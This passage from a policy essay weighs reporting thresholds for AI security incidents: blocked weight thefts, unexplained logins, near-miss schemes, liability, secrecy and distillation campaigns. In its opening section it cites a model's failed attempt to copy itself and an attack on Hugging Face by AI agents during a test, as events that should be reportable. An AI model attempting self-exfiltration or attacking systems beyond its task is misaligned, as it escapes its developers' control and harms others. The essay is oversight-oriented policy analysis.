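The table shows that a model's failed attempt to copy itself is clearly reportable only under Moran's bill, which doesn't require that the attempt could have succeeded. There are good reasons to set the threshold lower for a model than for a person. When a firewall stops a human intruder, the developer learns mainly about the firewall, but a blocked attempt by a model also shows how that model behaves. The developer can then try to reproduce the attempt, change the model's training or withdraw the model.

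The argument against a lower threshold is that models misbehave so often in tests that a developer could send an agency thousands of similar reports. Excluding tests designed to provoke the misbehaviour would reduce that number, but the exclusion would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened during a test designed for something else.

A better rule might depend on whether the behaviour is new. The developer would promptly report the first time a model tries to copy its weights, unless the attempt occurs in a test designed to elicit it. It could then count similar failed attempts by the same model in a periodic summary, unless one got further than before. Arnold and Llerena's argument that some types of event will matter less once people understand them thoroughly supports this approach. They would let an agency revise the categories by regulation, because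 a legislature can't predict which behaviour will still be surprising in two years.

The developer would have to decide whether two attempts were similar, and it would have some incentive to call a new method a variation on an old one. If it had to keep records of each attempt, an auditor could check its decisions.

### What the report is for

An agency that wants to help a victim needs a report quickly, even if it contains very few facts. To study trends, it needs consistent figures from many companies, but not urgently. To hold a company to account, it needs a full and accurate history, which is seldom available in the first week. A single threshold will serve at least one of these purposes badly. The GSA clause, for example, requires notice within 72 hours and then daily updates, which suits an emergency but is of little use for judging whether attacks are becoming more common.

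Who receives a report should depend on its purpose. An agency can receive a suspicion in confidence and drop it if it proves wrong. A company that publishes the same suspicion may alert an intruder, or frighten customers and move its share price over what turns out to be an engineer logging in on holiday. The threshold for telling customers should fall between those for telling an agency and telling the public. Customers need to hear of a likely breach of their data in time to protect it, but can do little about a failed attack that never put their data at risk.

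A low threshold can also increase the number of notifications sent to Congress. Under Moran's bill, the Commerce Department would have to inform ten congressional leaders of each report within 30 days of receiving it, or within 48 hours if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. One developer's 730 unresolved suspicions would then produce 7,300 notifications. Drafters could avoid this by having the department send Congress only the reports that an official had reviewed and considered significant.

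*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the FRONTIER Act because the government could "see a lot, but still only act on large events". The concern is fair if reports are meant to bring urgent help. An agency that learns of a blocked transfer on Friday needs staff who can examine the evidence and contact other developers that weekend. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that a reporting mandate doesn't create the capacity to respond. Both points support funding the office that receives the reports, but they justify a higher threshold only if legislators have already decided not to fund it.

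### Over-reporting, liability, secrecy and deliberate ignorance

The main disagreement is over how much information governments should receive before anyone is hurt. Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on the information most likely to change the understanding of risk, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. They also sensibly propose that reports requiring less work could cover a wider range of events, while narrow definitions would apply mainly to more demanding disclosures.

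The Frontier Model Forum's objection that broad rules bury serious reports has some support from banking. US banks must report suspicious transactions. They face penalties for missing one but are largely protected from lawsuits when they report an innocent customer. In the 2023 financial year, banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of its members in 2018 and found that a median of 4 per cent of their reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement.

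The institute wanted lighter rules, and a report that nobody follows up immediately can still help a later investigation. But the incentives closely resemble those in the federal AI bills. A developer could face penalties of $1 million or $2 million a day for not reporting, but no penalty for reporting too much. If the duty covered any suspicion, its lawyers would probably advise it to report everything. The rules should define the category by facts that a company can check, such as access to the weight server, so that it has less reason to report as a precaution.

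Companies also fear that an early report will be used against them. An engineer writing on the first night may blame the wrong person or admit to a mistake that never happened. Protection from lawsuits makes that engineer more candid, but it can hide negligence from people who were harmed. Legislators could limit the protection to first notices and near misses, where candour is most valuable and fewer people have been hurt. A developer would still answer for a completed theft on the basis of its final report and ordinary records.

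The need for secrecy is a stronger objection to low reporting thresholds than their supporters usually admit. An attacker who obtained a collection of reports about failed thefts would learn which defences stopped each attempt and how far it got. In January 2024 an intruder broke into CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data, but it had to warn the plants that someone might have seen their information.

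An agency can reduce this risk by asking for less detail in the first notice. The developer needs to report that an intruder reached the weight server, but probably not which control stopped the transfer or how it was configured. Officials could inspect those details at the developer's premises. Relying on inspections would slow the search for patterns across companies, so the agency would still need to collect at least the attacker's addresses and methods.

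Finally, a company may investigate less if every discovery creates a duty to report. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a duty arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a developer has a reason to skip them or do them less rigorously. A company has the same reason not to look closely at login alerts. A high reporting threshold doesn't solve this problem and may worsen it, because a company that avoids confirming an intrusion never has to report one. HIPAA's reasonable-diligence test and the duty to investigate in the 2023 contracting proposal are two remedies, and either could accompany a high threshold.

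### Making the credible-prospect test work

The credible-prospect test in Moran's bill is the right one for attempted theft, but developers would decide for themselves whether an attempt met it. Similarly, each utility writes its own criteria for attempts under the grid standard, and utilities have reported very little. Developers might also report very little unless the Commerce Department gave them a more definite test.

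The department could do this without a new law, because Moran's bill requires guidelines and tells the department to minimise "unnecessary ambiguity" in its rules. It could presume a credible prospect if the attacker had done any of the following:

- entered a system from which someone could read the weights;
- used a working password, key or other credential for such a system;
- disabled or got round a control that separated the weights from the rest of the network.

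A developer could rebut the presumption, but it would have to record its reasons and keep them for inspection. It might do so when an employee opened the wrong folder and copied nothing, although the bill probably makes such access reportable anyway. This test would always cover the transfer blocked at the storage system, but not random guesses at a public login page, however many there were.

This test asks whether the attacker reached a system that can access the model weights. It would miss an attacker who was one step away from such a system and might have succeeded the next day. But drafters have to set the threshold somewhere, and engineers can at least apply this one during an incident.

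### Totals for failed attempts

Developers could report blocked password guessing in a quarterly summary. The FRONTIER Act would require large frontier developers to send the Under Secretary a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and Congress could add a page on failed attacks. Arnold and Llerena note that evaluators such as METR favour periodic reporting because it saves time and doesn't encourage companies to rush assessments before releasing a model.

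A bare total of attempted attacks would be almost useless. One developer might count 50,000 rejected passwords as 50,000 attempts, while another might count them as one campaign. A rise in the total could also mean either more attacks or better detection. A useful summary would give the number of accounts targeted, the number of separate campaigns, the share aimed at staff with access to model weights, and any methods the developer hadn't seen before. Even with these details, officials should be cautious about comparing companies.

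The health-care standing notice gives the hospital no figures, so a quarterly summary would be more informative and would take little extra work. The hospital would receive four summaries a year instead of 18.25 million reports. The summaries would come too late to stop an attack in progress, but that is acceptable for attacks that have already failed at the outer barrier.

Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies anonymise and aggregate some reports, so that they aren't punished for finding problems. Such reports are better suited to tracking trends than to responding to emergencies, because an agency has to know who was attacked in order to help. Anonymity is also difficult in a small industry. If only six companies train models of a certain size, a few details about the computing cluster may reveal which one was attacked.

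### Short notices for suspicions and completed thefts

An unexplained valid login is the hardest event in the table to set a reporting threshold for. Each developer would send hundreds of notices if it had to report every such login, but a rule that exempted them all would have left the government unaware of the attack until the model weights were stolen.

One way to separate them is by what the account can reach. Suppose one suspicion in 50 involves an account that can read the weights or change who can. The developer in the example would then have about 15 of these a year instead of 730. It could have 24 hours to explain each one by speaking to the account's owner through a separate channel, and would have to send a short notice if it couldn't. An analyst could no longer close the alert on an assumption. This wouldn't have caught Tuesday's login if the engineer's account had no route to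 the weights, but it would catch the intruder when they moved to an account that did, if the move raised an alert.

The notice could be very short, stating when the login happened, what the account can reach, whether the developer has suspended it, and whom to telephone. For serious incidents that need a rapid response, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first if fuller reporting would interfere with containing the damage, then a thorough report after the event or when officials ask for one. The same form would suit a completed theft, which need not meet any further threshold of harm to be reportable. If the developer learned the next day that its engineer really had been on holiday, it could withdraw the notice in one line.

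GSA's March draft would have required suppliers to let agencies report operational concerns "without requiring incident classification". A similar channel for reports from suppliers to agencies could help a supplier that is unsure whether it has an incident. It would have less reason to spend three days deciding whether the event meets the definition.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that AI developers notify a government agency immediately after discovering an incident, and within 24 hours at most. The agency would then coordinate emergency containment if necessary, which is a reason for the short deadline.

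### Incidents defined before they happen

Ortega also proposes defining an incident as any event that weakens a claim in a developer's "national security case", whether or not it causes harm. The developer would write this case before releasing a frontier system, as a structured argument that the system doesn't pose national security risks, with evidence for each claim. One claim might be that the model can't help a technically skilled person who isn't a security expert find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting.

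This could produce sensible thresholds for attacks on weights if the case included claims about security. Suppose a developer claimed that no outsider could reach the system storing its weights. Fifty thousand rejected passwords would be consistent with that claim, so the developer would not have to report them. The intruder who reached the storage would disprove it, even though a later control blocked the transfer, so that intrusion would be reportable. Similarly, a model that tried to copy itself would disprove a claim that it had no tendency to do so. Reporting would depend on what each event showed about the defences, which is close to Arnold and Llerena's principle.

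The weakness is that the developer writes the claims. Almost no event would contradict a vague claim such as "our security is appropriate to the risk". A developer could also avoid reportable incidents by promising less, so an agency would have to set minimum contents for the case and be able to reject a poor one.

Ortega designed the proposal for publicly released systems but noted that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too. Without that extension, the proposal would not cover a theft of unreleased weights, and it would have fit the Hugging Face attack poorly because one of the models was an internal prototype.

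Ortega justifies the design by comparing AI with nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, which he says also define incidents clearly and include near misses. He argues that all four could kill thousands of people in a short time. Similar consequences are a good reason to take near misses seriously, but they don't show that the same threshold will work, because a nuclear plant doesn't have 50,000 near misses a day. The comparison is more convincing for events deep inside a developer's network, which should be about as rare as serious reactor faults.

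### Protected near-miss reports

Aviation has the best-known system for reporting near misses. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA has no power to punish anyone, which probably matters as much as the promise of confidentiality.

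A near-miss reporting system for AI could differ from aviation's in who reports. A pilot who nearly hits another aircraft knows about it at once and can file a report without asking the airline. At an AI developer, the person who sees a blocked transfer is an employee, and the company decides whether to tell anyone. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incidents, including security breaches, and asked where a whistleblower would currently go. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by letting members of the public report critical safety incidents through a confidential channel. The Under Secretary would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review the public's, so an employee's warning might go unread.

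Voluntary reporting suits events that a law can't easily define, such as a new phishing method that one company stopped. It is less suitable for an intruder at the server that stores a model's weights. A developer with a strong commercial reason to stay silent could do so, and the number of reports would depend on which developers chose to make them. A reasonable division would require reports of serious attempts under the credible-prospect test and leave the rest voluntary, with the same legal protection for both. If voluntary reports had better protection, a company might describe a serious attempt as minor to get it.

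### A separate measure for distillation

None of these tests works for distillation, because there is no storage system to reach and no moment at which the attempt succeeds. Drafters would need to measure scale instead, but a threshold is hard to choose. For the campaigns Anthropic described in 2026, a threshold of one million exchanges would have covered those it attributed to MiniMax and Moonshot AI but not the one it attributed to DeepSeek. A smaller campaign can still be valuable if the questions are well chosen, and a copier who knew the threshold could stop just below it or spread the questions over several suppliers.

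Coordination between accounts is probably a better sign of an attack than query volume. A large business may send a million questions in a week for ordinary reasons, but it seldom does so through hundreds of accounts opened with false details. A rule could require a report when a developer concludes that a group of fraudulent accounts has been systematically collecting answers to train another model. Developers already have to reach that conclusion to justify closing the accounts.

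The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in April 2026, deals with this directly. According to congress.wiki's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an automated summary, the State and Commerce departments would identify foreign actors that extract the abilities of American closed models and publish a list of them. Model owners could report attacks in confidence, and the government could respond with trade restrictions and sanctions. Under Moran's bill, the Commerce Department could instead add new types of reportable incident by regulation if they related to serious harm to national security or public safety.

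A longer deadline would be enough for reports of distillation campaigns. A campaign can last for weeks, the developer can close the accounts without outside help, and the evidence consists of patterns that take time to establish. Developers have a commercial interest in accusing their competitors, so the agency should ask for the account data behind an accusation before it puts anyone on a public list.
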